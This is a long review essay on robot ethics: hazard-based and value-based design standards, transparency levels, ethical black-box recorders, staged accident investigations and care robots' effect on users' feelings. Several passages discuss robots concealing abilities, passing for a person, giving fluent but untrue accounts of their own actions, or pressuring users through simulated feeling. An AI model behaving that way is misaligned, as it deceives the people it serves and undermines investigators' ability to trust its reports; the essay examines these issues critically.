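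They tried it on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. The participants were the five authors, three in the house and two online, with backgrounds in architecture, narrative analysis, ethics and assistive robotics. They gave Ari three functions: reminding the user to take medication, offering to set up a video call with a relative when the user's activity and facial expression suggest loneliness, and proposing stretching exercises when the user hasn't moved for a long time.

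For the video calls, MORE meant that Ari intervened more than the user expected. The group imagined one user who could not concentrate because of the interruptions, another who could no longer arrange calls without help, and a third who began to see their own facial expressions as a problem. For OPPOSITE, the group questioned the assumption that company is always welcome. Many cultures have customs of temporary seclusion, and a robot that kept offering calls during that time would be disrespectful.

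The workshop produced 21 entries, covering about a dozen different hazards, because several, such as lack of privacy, came up under both of the functions the group discussed. Two of these hazards were missing from the 2023 edition of BS 8611. "Erosion of confidence" occurs when Ari wrongly concludes that a user is lonely and the user, who trusts the robot, starts to doubt their own feelings. "Lack of associative control" occurs when Ari always presents company as a remedy for a bad mood, until the user associates friends with feeling low. Omitting erosion of confidence seems a real gap in the standard, especially for users whose memory or judgement is already uncertain. Lack of associative control is more speculative. Menon and colleagues cite psychological research on how mental associations influence later choices, but they give no case of a robot altering them.

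It is also unclear how much the guidewords contributed. Most participants thought the group could have found the four simplest hazards under MORE without them, but would probably have missed the three subtler ones, including erosion of confidence. However, the participants were judging a method they had invented, and no second group analysed the same robot without guidewords. Menon and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and propose a larger study with more varied participants.

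The group ran out of time before it reached the medication reminder, although the guidewords suit it well. EARLY and LATE cover doses at the wrong time, and MORE covers nagging. Under OPPOSITE, the reminders might annoy the woman so much that she takes fewer pills. IN ADDITION covers other things the robot does that she does not expect, such as sending the message to her daughter.

### Starting from values

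IEEE 7000 is a standard for systems in general, not only robots. ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022 as 24748-7000. It describes a process for organisations to follow when they design a system. The standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms that apply values such as fairness and privacy (ISO, 2022).

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), who both helped to write the IEEE 7000 standard, Spiekermann as vice-chair of the project, explain its process in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. They show why it is needed with two voice assistants from 2017. When a user said "I am so sad", the American Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the Russian Yandex assistant answered "No one said life is a fun event". Neither reply would stand out on a list of hazards, but the first conveys compassion and the second toughness. Millions of children might grow up with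 either, so someone ought to have chosen deliberately which to convey.

Before the process starts, the organisation has to commit enough time and money to it, secure the support of senior managers and be willing to involve outsiders. A "value lead", who knows both engineering and moral philosophy, guides the work. The team then describes the system in use, including its setting, the data it collects and the partner companies that supply parts of it. It also identifies the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects, whether or not they use it.

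The team and stakeholder representatives next answer three questions, each based on a moral theory. The utilitarian question is which human, social or economic values the system would affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale. The question from virtue ethics is how the system would affect its users' character in the long run. The question from duty ethics is which personal principles affected by the system the team members consider important enough to preserve in society. If the system is meant for a culture with its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on that tradition.

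There tend to be many answers. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 positive values it could promote. The team therefore groups the answers under "core values", which people want for their own sake, and "value qualities", which are the forms a core value takes in a particular case. In a shop with an app for older customers, the core value might be helpfulness and the value quality quick access to a sales assistant. The feature that makes this possible would be a large green help button in the app.

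Since people rarely mention everything that matters, the team completes each group from the law and the philosophical literature. For robots, it could also use the HRI Value Compass, a web tool presented in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) and built from 43 publications and two focus groups with ethics experts. The initial list behind the tool includes autonomy, where the concerns are emotional and physical dependency, and privacy, where they are consent and profiling. The list has a narrow geographic base, since everyone who wrote the 43 publications worked in North America or Western Europe.

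Company leaders and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values using the standard's seven criteria. Stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm. The organisation should not use people merely as a means to an end, and its leaders should be able to take responsibility for the priorities according to their own principles. The priorities should fit the organisation's stated ethics and its business mission. The organisation should also preserve the environment as far as possible and consider existing ethical guidelines.

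Finally, the team turns each value quality into a requirement that it can check. "Informed consent", for instance, becomes a requirement that users can consent easily, after reading information that is instantly accessible and that laypeople understand. The team asks what could prevent the system from meeting the requirement and designs a control against each threat. For high-risk systems, it also estimates how likely the threats are and how much damage they could do, which makes this step a risk assessment. A numbered "value register" links every technical feature to the value behind it, so an engineer who later wants to remove a confirmation screen, for example, can look up why it is there.

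Spiekermann and Winkler advise teams not to start from a ready-made list of values, because it can influence what they find. They describe a class exercise on a system that tracks older customers' location in a fashion shop. Students who had read a list of principles named privacy as the most important issue. Another group had no list but visited the shop and talked to customers. They decided that helpfulness mattered most and that the customers cared less about privacy if they got help in return. Only the second group visited the shop, so the difference may come from the visit rather than the list.

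### Does the extra work find more problems?

*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compared the three moral questions with ordinary product planning. The participants were 71 master's students of information systems in Vienna. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear and 35, mostly in pairs, on a telemedicine system. After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, they drew up a product roadmap, a plan of future features based on technology, competitors and customers' needs. Several weeks later, after six hours on the three moral theories, they analysed the same product again. The researchers counted only second-round ideas that the same person or team had not had in the first round.

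| Average per participant or team | Product roadmap | Further ideas from the moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Ideas that relate to a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |

No student's roadmap for an internet-connected toy with cameras mentioned anything that could go wrong, probably in large part because of the instructions. The roadmap task asked for product ideas, while the utilitarian task explicitly asked for harms as well as benefits. The students also did the tasks in the same order, so they knew more about the product the second time. A fairer test would include a group that listed everything that could go wrong, either without a moral theory or using BS 8611. The study gives good reason to think that teams should look for harms deliberately, but it does not establish that they need Aristotle and Kant to do so, or that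 starting from values finds more problems than starting from harms.

The differences between the three questions are better evidence that the theories contribute something. The utilitarian question yielded 9.3 value ideas on average, the virtue ethics question 5.9 and the duty ethics question 2.5. The duty question came last and repeated ideas did not count, so its figure understates what it could produce alone. Of the 47 virtues that the students identified, 44 came from the virtue ethics question. Virtue ethics prompts questions that a list of harms can easily miss, such as how constant digital company affects a child's courage once the toy is gone.

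The only environmental value the students found was a greener city, for the courier app, and they found none for the teddy bear. Winfield and Winkle, who worked from a standard that includes a group of environmental hazards, found three such hazards in a very similar toy. A list reminds people of what they would otherwise forget, though it also steers them, as Spiekermann and Winkler fear. A sensible team would talk to users first and consult the list afterwards.

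All of this evidence concerns ideas on paper. Winkler (2023) points out in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* that nobody has developed the same software in parallel under different frameworks and compared the results. Case studies indicate that the process is demanding and can change a design substantially. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that the process would change 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. At a telemedicine company, management had already fixed the business purpose before the process began, and was reluctant to change much.

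Winkler's criticisms deserve some weight because he belonged to the standard's working group and wrote his thesis under Spiekermann. He considers the value lead "too powerful and therefore dangerous", because the same person helps to identify the values, negotiates over them and writes the record. He also knows of no worked-out method for combining IEEE 7000 with agile development, in which programmers plan little in advance and release software in quick cycles. Many companies now work this way, so the lack of a method limits who can use the standard.

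### A refused dose, assessed twice

Suppose the reminder robot messages the woman's daughter whenever her mother refuses a dose. An assessor using BS 8611 would find at least three hazards: a breach of privacy, lack of informed consent and loss of autonomy. Likelihood is easy to rate, because if the woman refuses two doses a month, the robot sends 24 messages a year. Severity is harder to rate. A single message may cause no more than an awkward telephone call, but after a year of them the woman might be flushing pills down the toilet so that the robot logs them as taken, which would leave her doctor with a false record.

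The assessor would then look for measures, starting with the design. The simplest is to keep the log inside the robot and send nothing. If some families want the messages, the maker can add a safeguard by keeping the function off until the woman herself turns it on and having the robot tell her before it sends anything. A paragraph in the manual would do little, since the daughter is probably the one who reads it.

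To check these measures, a tester confirms that the robot sends no messages while the function is off, and a lawyer examines how health data is handled. A month after users set up the robot, researchers also ask them who can see the log. They wait because a user may forget agreeing to monitoring, as Menon and colleagues noted about Ari.

BS 8611 also sets out the general principle that the ethical risk of a robot should not be higher than that of a human operator performing the same action. A good home carer would talk to the woman about the skipped pill before ringing her daughter, so a robot that tells the daughter without first talking to the woman violates this principle.

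A team that uses IEEE 7000 would start earlier. It would trace the information from the robot to the maker's servers and the daughter's phone, and it would interview mothers, daughters, doctors and care workers. The utilitarian question covers harms and also benefits, such as fewer missed doses and less worry for the daughter. The question about character is how years of messages would affect both women. The mother may learn to hide things, and the daughter may check the app instead of calling. The team might answer the question about duty with the principle that a competent adult may refuse treatment without explaining herself to her family.

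These people want different things. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and sorted the ethical points in them into hazards and opportunities. They had to put arguments about conflicts between groups of people in a separate category of unsettled questions. In the ranking, daughters might well outvote mothers, particularly if daughters buy most of the robots. The criteria are supposed to correct this, because the team has to take human rights and data protection law into account. The register could then contain the following chain:

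1. Core value: autonomy.
2. Value quality: control over who learns of a refused dose.
3. Requirement: the user decides for each medicine who receives a message, and can change her decision by voice within 30 seconds.
4. Threat: the daughter sets up the robot and turns the messages on for herself.
5. Control: the robot asks the woman aloud to confirm, and asks again every month.

Some requirements apply to the company rather than the machine. For example, its support staff should refuse if a relative calls and asks them to turn on the messages.

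Both procedures lead to the same default, which keeps the messages off until the woman chooses to turn them on. BS 8611 reaches it faster, but IEEE 7000 also identifies the daughter's wish for reassurance, which does not appear on a list of harms. If she mostly wants to know that her mother is all right, the maker could give the mother a button that sends a good-morning greeting, and many families might never need the medication report. A team that starts from harms could have the same idea, but the procedure does not prompt it to ask what the daughter hopes for.

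### Do scores make rights tradeable?

Many people will find it odd to rate a violation of someone's privacy as a "medium" risk, and not just as a matter of taste. If risk combines probability with severity, every harm needs a place on a common scale, so enough of one harm can outweigh another. Suppose a team gives an avoidable hospital admission a severity of 1,000 and an unwanted message to a relative a severity of 1. The maker should then switch the messages on for everyone, without asking, if they prevent more than one admission per 1,000 messages. Raising the severity of a message to 10 or 100 only raises this threshold. A right to refuse treatment in private is supposed to prevent this, since it protects the woman even when overriding her would do more good on balance.

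Some of the wording in BS 8611 strengthens the objection. "As low as reasonably practicable" allows a maker to leave some risk in place because removing it would cost too much. The comparison with a human operator depends on how well the human behaves, so in a care home where staff routinely discuss residents' medicines in the corridor, a robot could do the same and pass.

Probability is also a poor measure of some violations. A hacker may or may not steal the medication log, so it makes sense to estimate how likely that is. But the robot sends the message to the daughter whenever it works as designed. Rating the likelihood of that message as "high" is correct, but it leaves out the more important fact that somebody decided to build this feature.

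The best reply is that a team can first rule out designs that violate a right on purpose and then use ratings to choose among the rest. The second step requires ratings because any log may leak, as may the records in a doctor's filing cabinet. A designer who accepted no risk of a breach could not store anything. Asking how likely a leak is and how much it would hurt the woman does not disrespect her, because the answer determines how strongly the log is encrypted.

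Both procedures allow this kind of filter. Winfield and Winkle recommended removing RoboTed's child-minder function without weighing its convenience against its dangers. BS 8611 includes a legal assessment, which a design that breaks data protection law should fail whatever its score. But the standard does not tell the assessor to apply such a filter first, so a careless team could score everything and stop there.

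Spiekermann and Winkler write that the IEEE 7000 process does not treat core values as trade-offs, and one of the seven criteria forbids using people merely as a means. In their fashion shop example, the customers ranked helpfulness above privacy, but the law and human rights agreements would raise privacy at least far enough for the system to comply with them.

This is a partial answer, because a ranking still determines which value the engineers spend time on. Winkler observes that the standard does not allow for conflicts between values, and says that practice will have to show whether anyone can develop a successful system that way. The refused dose suggests that the conflicts remain. The mother's privacy and the daughter's reassurance are compatible as long as a greeting is enough for the daughter. If it isn't, the team has to put one value ahead of the other, and should record which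 one and why.

The filter also depends on knowing whose decision it is. If the woman's memory is failing, she may be refusing the pill because she thinks she has already taken it. Always respecting refusals will leave some confused people without their medicine, while overriding them will also override some people who know what they are doing. Whatever rule about rights the maker adopts, it must still estimate how often each mistake would happen and how bad it would be. The maker can reduce the problem by having the robot ask the woman, while she can still decide, whom it should tell if she becomes confused.

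## How can anyone find out why a robot did what it did?

However carefully a maker assesses a robot before selling it, some of the estimates will be wrong, and eventually somebody will have to explain an accident. Suppose the reminder robot announces the same dose twice one morning, and the woman takes both and ends up in hospital. The sensor in the pillbox may have failed, her daughter may have changed the timetable the night before, or the robot may have misheard "I've had it" as "I haven't". Each fault would need a different repair, and perhaps a different party would be to blame, but nobody can tell which one occurred without a record of that morning.

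In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argue that finding out how and why a robot caused an accident is essential to establishing who is responsible. They therefore want robots to carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. In their later paper on ethical governance, they say more generally that people should be able to learn the reason for any decision an autonomous system makes, especially a harmful one.

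Product liability law can make a company pay for a defective robot even if nobody learns which part of it failed, so the claim that nobody can be responsible without such a record is too strong if taken literally. But the maker would still not know what to repair, and when several people were involved, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the accident, which here would be the woman who swallowed the pills. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites the researcher M. C. Elish, who calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame for failures they only partly controlled.

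Knowing what a robot did is often not enough. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) give the example of a driverless car that breaks the speed limit. Its software may contain the wrong limit for that road, or it may have calculated that speeding was the only way to avoid a crash. The recorded speed would be the same in both cases, but the first calls for better data and the second raises the question of whether the law should allow the manoeuvre. Fisher and colleagues note that German law did not allow it, even to save a life.

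### Transparency in levels

The standard IEEE 7001-2021 defines transparency in a way that an assessor can check. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) introduced the draft, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) reports that IEEE has since ratified it. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. A robot that explained an extra reminder by saying it had been worried would not meet the honesty requirement.

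The draft names five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, because the engineer who repairs a robot and the person who lives with it need different information. An assessor decides for each level whether the required feature is present or not. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed robot already offered in 2021, and some of the higher levels depended on unfinished research. In abbreviated form, the scales for two of the groups are as follows:

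| Level | For the user | For an accident investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that captures and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A dated and timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in an existing open or industry format that also includes high-level decisions |
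| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | No requirement | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

For the public, level 1 means that people are likely to recognise the robot as a machine, and level 2 means that they can find out where its sensors are and what data it stores. Certifiers need at least documents on how the maker tested the system. At higher levels they may get the source code and whatever they need to repeat the tests, including details of the training data if the system learns. Lawyers also want to know about the company. Their scale runs from certified quality management, through an ethical risk assessment and established ethical governance processes, to a complete audit trail of all three.

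A robot complies with the draft of IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a printed manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues admit that saying only that a robot complies would be misleading, and they expect the maker to report the result for every group. They leave the choice of level to the maker, who should base it on an ethical risk assessment such as the one in BS 8611. A buyer who sees "complies with IEEE 7001" on a box should therefore ask which level the robot reached for each of the five groups.

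### Assessing one robot and specifying another

The standard has two uses. In a system transparency assessment, somebody examines an existing robot and records which levels it reaches, with evidence for each. In a system transparency specification, a maker decides before or during design which levels a new robot will need, and these become requirements for the engineers.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate both with imaginary examples. They assess RoboTED, the smart teddy bear from the ethical risk assessment, and write a specification for nextVac, a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and now wants to sell them to hospitals and care homes.

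| Group | RoboTED, as assessed | nextVac's cleaner, as specified |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| General public | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

RoboTED reaches level 2 for investigators only because the earlier risk assessment led to the addition of a data recorder. The nextVac specification also gives reasons for the levels it leaves out. The cleaner does not have to answer questions because it has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds, and it does not have to log its reasons because it does not learn.

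These reasons are sensible, and they reveal a weakness in the bear. RoboTED talks through a chatbot in the cloud, so its behaviour is much harder to predict than a vacuum cleaner's, yet it gives its users no more explanation. The assessment correctly records levels 1 and 2, but it does not cover whether they are adequate. Judging that requires a specification, which sets out what the bear should have achieved.

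If the reminder robot comes with a manual describing what it does when its user takes, misses or refuses a dose, it scores 1 for its user. It scores 0 for an accident investigator because it logs doses but not sensor readings or motor outputs, and it cannot play back the situation around it. After the double dose, an investigator could establish that the woman took two tablets but not why the robot spoke twice.

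A maker who wrote a specification first would probably aim for levels 3 and 4 for the user and skip level 2, as the draft permits for this group. A woman in her eighties is more likely to ask a question than to open a simulation. Winfield and colleagues suggest that a user might ask a care robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine. She should also be able to ask what it would do if she refused the medicine, and if her daughter would get a message, the answer should say so. For investigators, the maker should aim for level 4, because the logged reason would let them tell a broken pillbox sensor from a misheard reply.

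### What an ethical black box records

A robot needs a recorder to reach those levels for investigators. An ethical black box logs a robot's inputs, internal decisions and actions so that people can reconstruct an incident. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a first draft of an open standard for one, which anyone can use for free, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They call it "ethical" because they think deploying a social robot without one is irresponsible.

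The log consists of text records. One identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details, and another gives the number of records in the log and the period they cover. The rest contain data from the robot, each with a date, a time and labelled fields, such as motor commands, the actual positions of the motors, battery level, touch and infrared readings, sound clips, camera stills, the user's commands and the robot's replies. One field holds a code for the robot's decision and, optionally, a reason. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot logs the readings of eight infrared sensors, decision code 20 and the words "obstacle detected" as it turns left.

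By default, the recorder stores motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and a camera image every ten seconds, and it logs commands as they occur. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot disturb the robot. The robot therefore cannot use the recorder to answer a user who asks "why did you do that?", as Winfield and colleagues concede in a footnote, although a maker could keep a second copy of the data for that purpose.

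A collision could fall entirely between two records taken two seconds apart, since the reminder robot in the earlier braking example needed only 0.8 seconds to react and stop. A maker should therefore log contacts the moment they happen, as the draft already does with commands. Overwriting old data can also erase evidence of harm that builds slowly. A flight recorder keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, which is enough for a fall, but a robot that wears its user down with reminders does so over months, and the early evidence would be gone.

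The draft also makes nearly every data field optional, presumably because robots have such different parts. Even the field for decisions is optional, so a recorder that stored little more than the time would conform. Each maker chooses its own decision codes, so an investigator needs the maker's list to read them. The checksum on each record reveals accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) invites corrections and calls the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format.

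### Who may read the record

The draft therefore contains no rule on who may read the log, although a log from a private home is highly personal. One image every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day. The images in the draft's example are about 307 kilobytes each. At that size, and written out as text as the draft requires, a day's images fill about 5.3 gigabytes. A 32-gigabyte memory card would hold about six days of the log, including the woman's visitors and every pill she refused.

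The maker could store less personal data. The specification for nextVac excludes all personal data, which is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner. But if the reminder robot logs only "no person detected" and discards the image, an investigator cannot check whether someone was lying in front of it. As a compromise, the robot could overwrite images within minutes and preserve them only after a contact, a fall or an emergency call. Encryption would protect the stored data from thieves, but not from whoever holds the key.

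Deciding who should hold that key is harder because the record serves two conflicting purposes, learning from accidents and assigning blame. Safety investigators in aviation keep these strictly apart, as Winfield and colleagues explain in their framework for robot accidents. Information from major accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims, so that people can speak openly. Yet Winfield and Jirotka first proposed the ethical black box partly to establish accountability, and IEEE 7001 includes lawyers among the people it should benefit.

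If safety investigators alone could read the log, an injured woman could not use a recording made in her own home against the company that sold her the robot. It would be fairer to give her the raw recording and keep confidential only what witnesses tell the investigators. Relatives should not get access merely because they are curious, since that would give the daughter another way to learn about refused doses.

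### Rehearsing accidents

Somebody has to interpret even a good record. RoboTIPS, a British research project that began in 2019, developed a procedure for investigating robot accidents and then staged accidents to test it. Investigators want to know what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. To find out why, Winfield and colleagues adopt "why-because analysis", in which the team draws a graph of causes and checks each link by asking whether the later event would still have occurred without the earlier one.

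One worked example concerns Rose, an imaginary older woman whose robot fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor while the robot wanders about. The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the housing complex, get a health report from her doctor, and read 24 hours of data from the robot's ethical black box. They find that Rose slipped while reaching for a high cupboard. The robot had intermittently lost contact with the hub that connects the devices in her flat, so it received no data from the sensors that should have detected her fall. Its own sensors were also faulty, almost certainly because the cleaner wiped it with disinfectant every week.

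Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but this fails the test for a cause, because the bracelet sent its signal through the same hub and would have failed even if she had worn it. The team concludes that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. It recommends adding a backup connection over the mobile network and having the robot report connection faults to an engineer. The robot had asked aloud for help several times, but only Rose was there to hear it, and she probably did not understand the problem.

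The researchers invented both the accident and the evidence, so the example explains the method but doesn't test it. Staging the accident with real people is a better test. During the pandemic, the project rehearsed this online with volunteers playing witnesses to a similar accident. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes these sessions and treats the recorder's data as another form of witness testimony.

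In April 2022 the team ran a pilot in a studio flat in Bristol with a Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. Five colleagues played the victim, the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager. Only the victim knew the whole plot. Two colleagues from Oxford, who knew none of it, inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the log. Winfield reports that they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety did the same at the full event in July.

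The second scenario, in June 2023, concerned a girl whose attachment to a robotic dog had become addictive and stressful, partly because a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, to avoid exposing a child to psychological harm. According to RoboTIPS, the investigators used testimony and the log to find the cause of the misbehaviour. A log can show when a toy began to act differently, but the investigators would have had to learn about the girl's distress from people.

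*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports the third and most informative case in detail. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker called Paul wore a powered exoskeleton on his arms. In the story, Paul quarrels with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and goes on lifting boxes alone. A box then falls on his face, and the paramedic finds that the exoskeleton has stiffened around his arm. The recorder logged 12 values a second, six on muscle signals and the resulting decisions and six on the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. During the simulation, a real fault left the recorder without data from the muscle sensors.

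The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The log showed no arm movement by the exoskeleton at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed him, but without the muscle data they had little confidence in this. They were much more confident about the second accident. Every value in the log had dropped to zero as the box fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had disconnected it.

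The zeros alone do not prove a power loss, because a failed recorder could also have produced them. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros clear and unambiguous evidence, but they also recommend that future recorders store a regular "heartbeat" signal to distinguish the two cases. The evidence for a power loss was convincing because the zeros matched Paul's statement that the device had stopped responding and the paramedic's account of the stiff arm.

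The investigators recommended, among other things, that the exoskeleton should not freeze under load when the power fails. IEEE 7009, a standard on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, addresses this problem. It complements a recorder, which can explain an accident but can't make it less severe. The investigators also found the data hard to read and asked for a tool to display them, which level 5 of IEEE 7001 would provide. In hindsight, they would have looked at the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions, but they also saw a danger in doing so, because incomplete data can still persuade people.

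These exercises show that investigators can combine logs and testimony to reach the right answer. They provide weaker evidence that the recorder was responsible for that success, because no second team investigated the same accident without one. The missing muscle data unintentionally provided the closest thing to such a comparison.

When a robot causes an accident outside the laboratory, it is unclear who should investigate. Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent of an air accident investigation branch for social robots, and doubted that the English regulators of care and workplace safety had the expertise. They would like the investigating team to include an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a manager from the place where the accident happened and an engineer from the manufacturer. For a robot in a private home, they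 thought the only recourse might be the manufacturer, which has an interest in the result. Nobody counts minor accidents either. They knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because a newspaper reported it.

### When the decision comes from a neural network

The care robot and exoskeleton cases each had a definite cause to find, because the team had programmed the Pepper with a fixed behaviour and deliberately cut the exoskeleton's power. Real investigators may not have that advantage. Many robots rely on artificial neural networks, whose output depends on a very large number of values set during training. Winfield and Jirotka think it is more or less impossible to find out why such a network made a particular decision by looking inside it. They claim only that a recorder would make the reason easier to find.

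A robot's decisions are easier to trace when it follows explicit rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a recorder for a robot with an "ethical governor", a module that checks possible actions against ethical rules. If the recorder stores the governor's successive internal states, an investigator can see exactly why the robot chose wrongly. For example, if a reminder robot ignored someone's refusal to take a dose, its log might read "dose overdue, no refusal heard, repeat reminder", which would place the mistake in the second step. If a network instead turns sound and images directly into actions, the log contains only the sound, the images and the repeated reminder. It would not show whether the network missed the refusal or had learned in training that people give in after the fourth reminder.

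Requiring a robot to log a reason does not ensure that people can find out why it acted, because software can produce a plausible sentence that has little to do with what determined the action. The working group behind IEEE 7001 debated whether explanations were desirable, since they add the system's interpretation and possibly its errors. Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

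The problem has become more pressing as robots have become more articulate. In the 2024 conference paper *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues note that AI now enables robots to create detailed accounts of their own behaviour, and consider what this means for accident investigations. It is sensible to treat such an account like a human witness's testimony and check it against the log. The account may help investigators find the relevant minute in the log, but its fluency is not evidence that it is true.

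Recent work helps more with locating a fault than with explaining it. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of the governance of AI systems that act in the physical world, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency for these systems must cover decisions made in real time from changing sensor data. They also stress that an error in one component passes to the next. In one of their cases, a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a street in San Francisco because its perception software misclassified the situation and its planning software then pulled the car over instead of keeping it still. If a recorder stores what each component passes on, investigators can trace the error to perception even if nobody can say why the perception network went wrong.

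Investigators can also run experiments. Suppose the reminder robot drove into the woman as she lay on a dark rug. Engineers can feed the recorded image to a copy of the network, lighten the rug and see whether the network now detects her. This is the same test that why-because analysis applies to events, and it may be enough to prevent the next accident. It does not fully explain the network's output, since other changes to the image might have the same effect. It also works only if the recorder kept the decisive image and the maker still has the exact software that was running. The recorder keeps one image every ten seconds, so whether it captures the decisive one is a matter of luck. Under the draft standard for the ethical black box, recording the robot's version number is optional.

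## What may a robot do to its user's feelings and choices?

Suppose the reminder robot's log shows that it said "I missed you" whenever the woman came home, and that over the year she went out less and less. The log is complete and the robot worked as its maker intended, but people could still disagree about whether the maker did anything wrong.

The answer depends on which of four practices the robot engages in. It may pass for a person, act as if it had feelings, encourage its user to depend on it, or nudge her, which means steering her choices without forbidding any option or changing what it costs. These practices often occur together, but they can also occur separately. For example, a robot that identifies itself as a machine can still claim to be lonely, and one with a flat, mechanical voice can still wear its user down.

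### Passing for a person

Whether people think somebody is there affects what they confide, whose advice they take and when they feel it would be rude to walk away. If the woman believes a nurse is speaking through the robot, she may follow medical advice she would otherwise check. Few household robots could fool anyone by sight, so the risk is greatest with voices on the telephone, very lifelike humanoids and users who are confused. This kind of deception is hard to defend in a product, since the maker could tell the truth. The clearest exceptions are cases where people have agreed to it, such as a play.

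A user may also mistake a human operator for a robot. Some makers of home robots use remote human operators for tasks that the software cannot yet do. A notice reading "I am a robot" would then mislead the woman about who can see into her bedroom. The assessment of RoboTed raised a similar problem, because the child could not tell when her parents were listening through the bear. A rule about identity should therefore also require the robot to announce a human operator.

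### Acting as if it cared

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a strict case against simulated feeling in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He argued that owners can benefit significantly from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is, and that designers who encourage the delusion act unethically. But people cry at films without believing that anyone has died, so they can enjoy pretence without being deluded. Sparrow's argument is stronger for users who cannot keep the pretence in mind, such as small children and people with dementia.

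John Danaher, also a philosopher, draws the line elsewhere in *Robot Betrayal* (2020). He doubts that it should count as deception when a robot signals a feeling it lacks, provided the robot behaves consistently. He regards hiding an ability as the serious wrong. For example, a robot might turn its head away, as a polite guest would, while another camera keeps recording.

Danaher seems right that, for most adults, concealment is worse than simulated feeling. The woman loses little if she knows the robot feels no warmth when it says "good morning", but she loses much more if its friendly chat distracts her from the fact that it is reporting to her daughter. Simulated feeling can still do harm when nothing is hidden. If the robot looks sad each time she refuses a pill, refusing becomes harder, even though she knows the sadness is programmed.

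### Comfort in dementia care

Dementia care offers both the best argument for pretence and the most worrying cases. In a review of the literature on elderly care, Leineweber and colleagues found the view that deception is a particular risk when a robot resembles a person or an animal and its user has dementia. Another objection in some of the publications is that a robot may satisfy emotional needs only superficially. But according to one of them, the alternative to a robot's company for many older people in a pandemic was no company.

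Whether that reply holds depends on what the robot replaces. A resident loses no human contact if the robot fills an hour in which nobody would have come, but she loses some if the care home then cuts its staff.

The best-known example is Paro, a furry robotic baby seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), Wendy Moyle and colleagues reported a trial with 415 residents of 28 Australian care facilities. They randomly assigned each facility to Paro, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care. Residents who got a seal spent 15 minutes with it three times a week for ten weeks.

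In video recordings, residents given the robot seal Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than those given usual care, although a standard questionnaire found no difference in agitation. Compared with a switched-off Paro, the working robot only made residents look and talk more. Much of the comfort may therefore come from having something soft to hold. A care home that wants to calm residents could try a plush toy first, since it requires less pretence than a robot.

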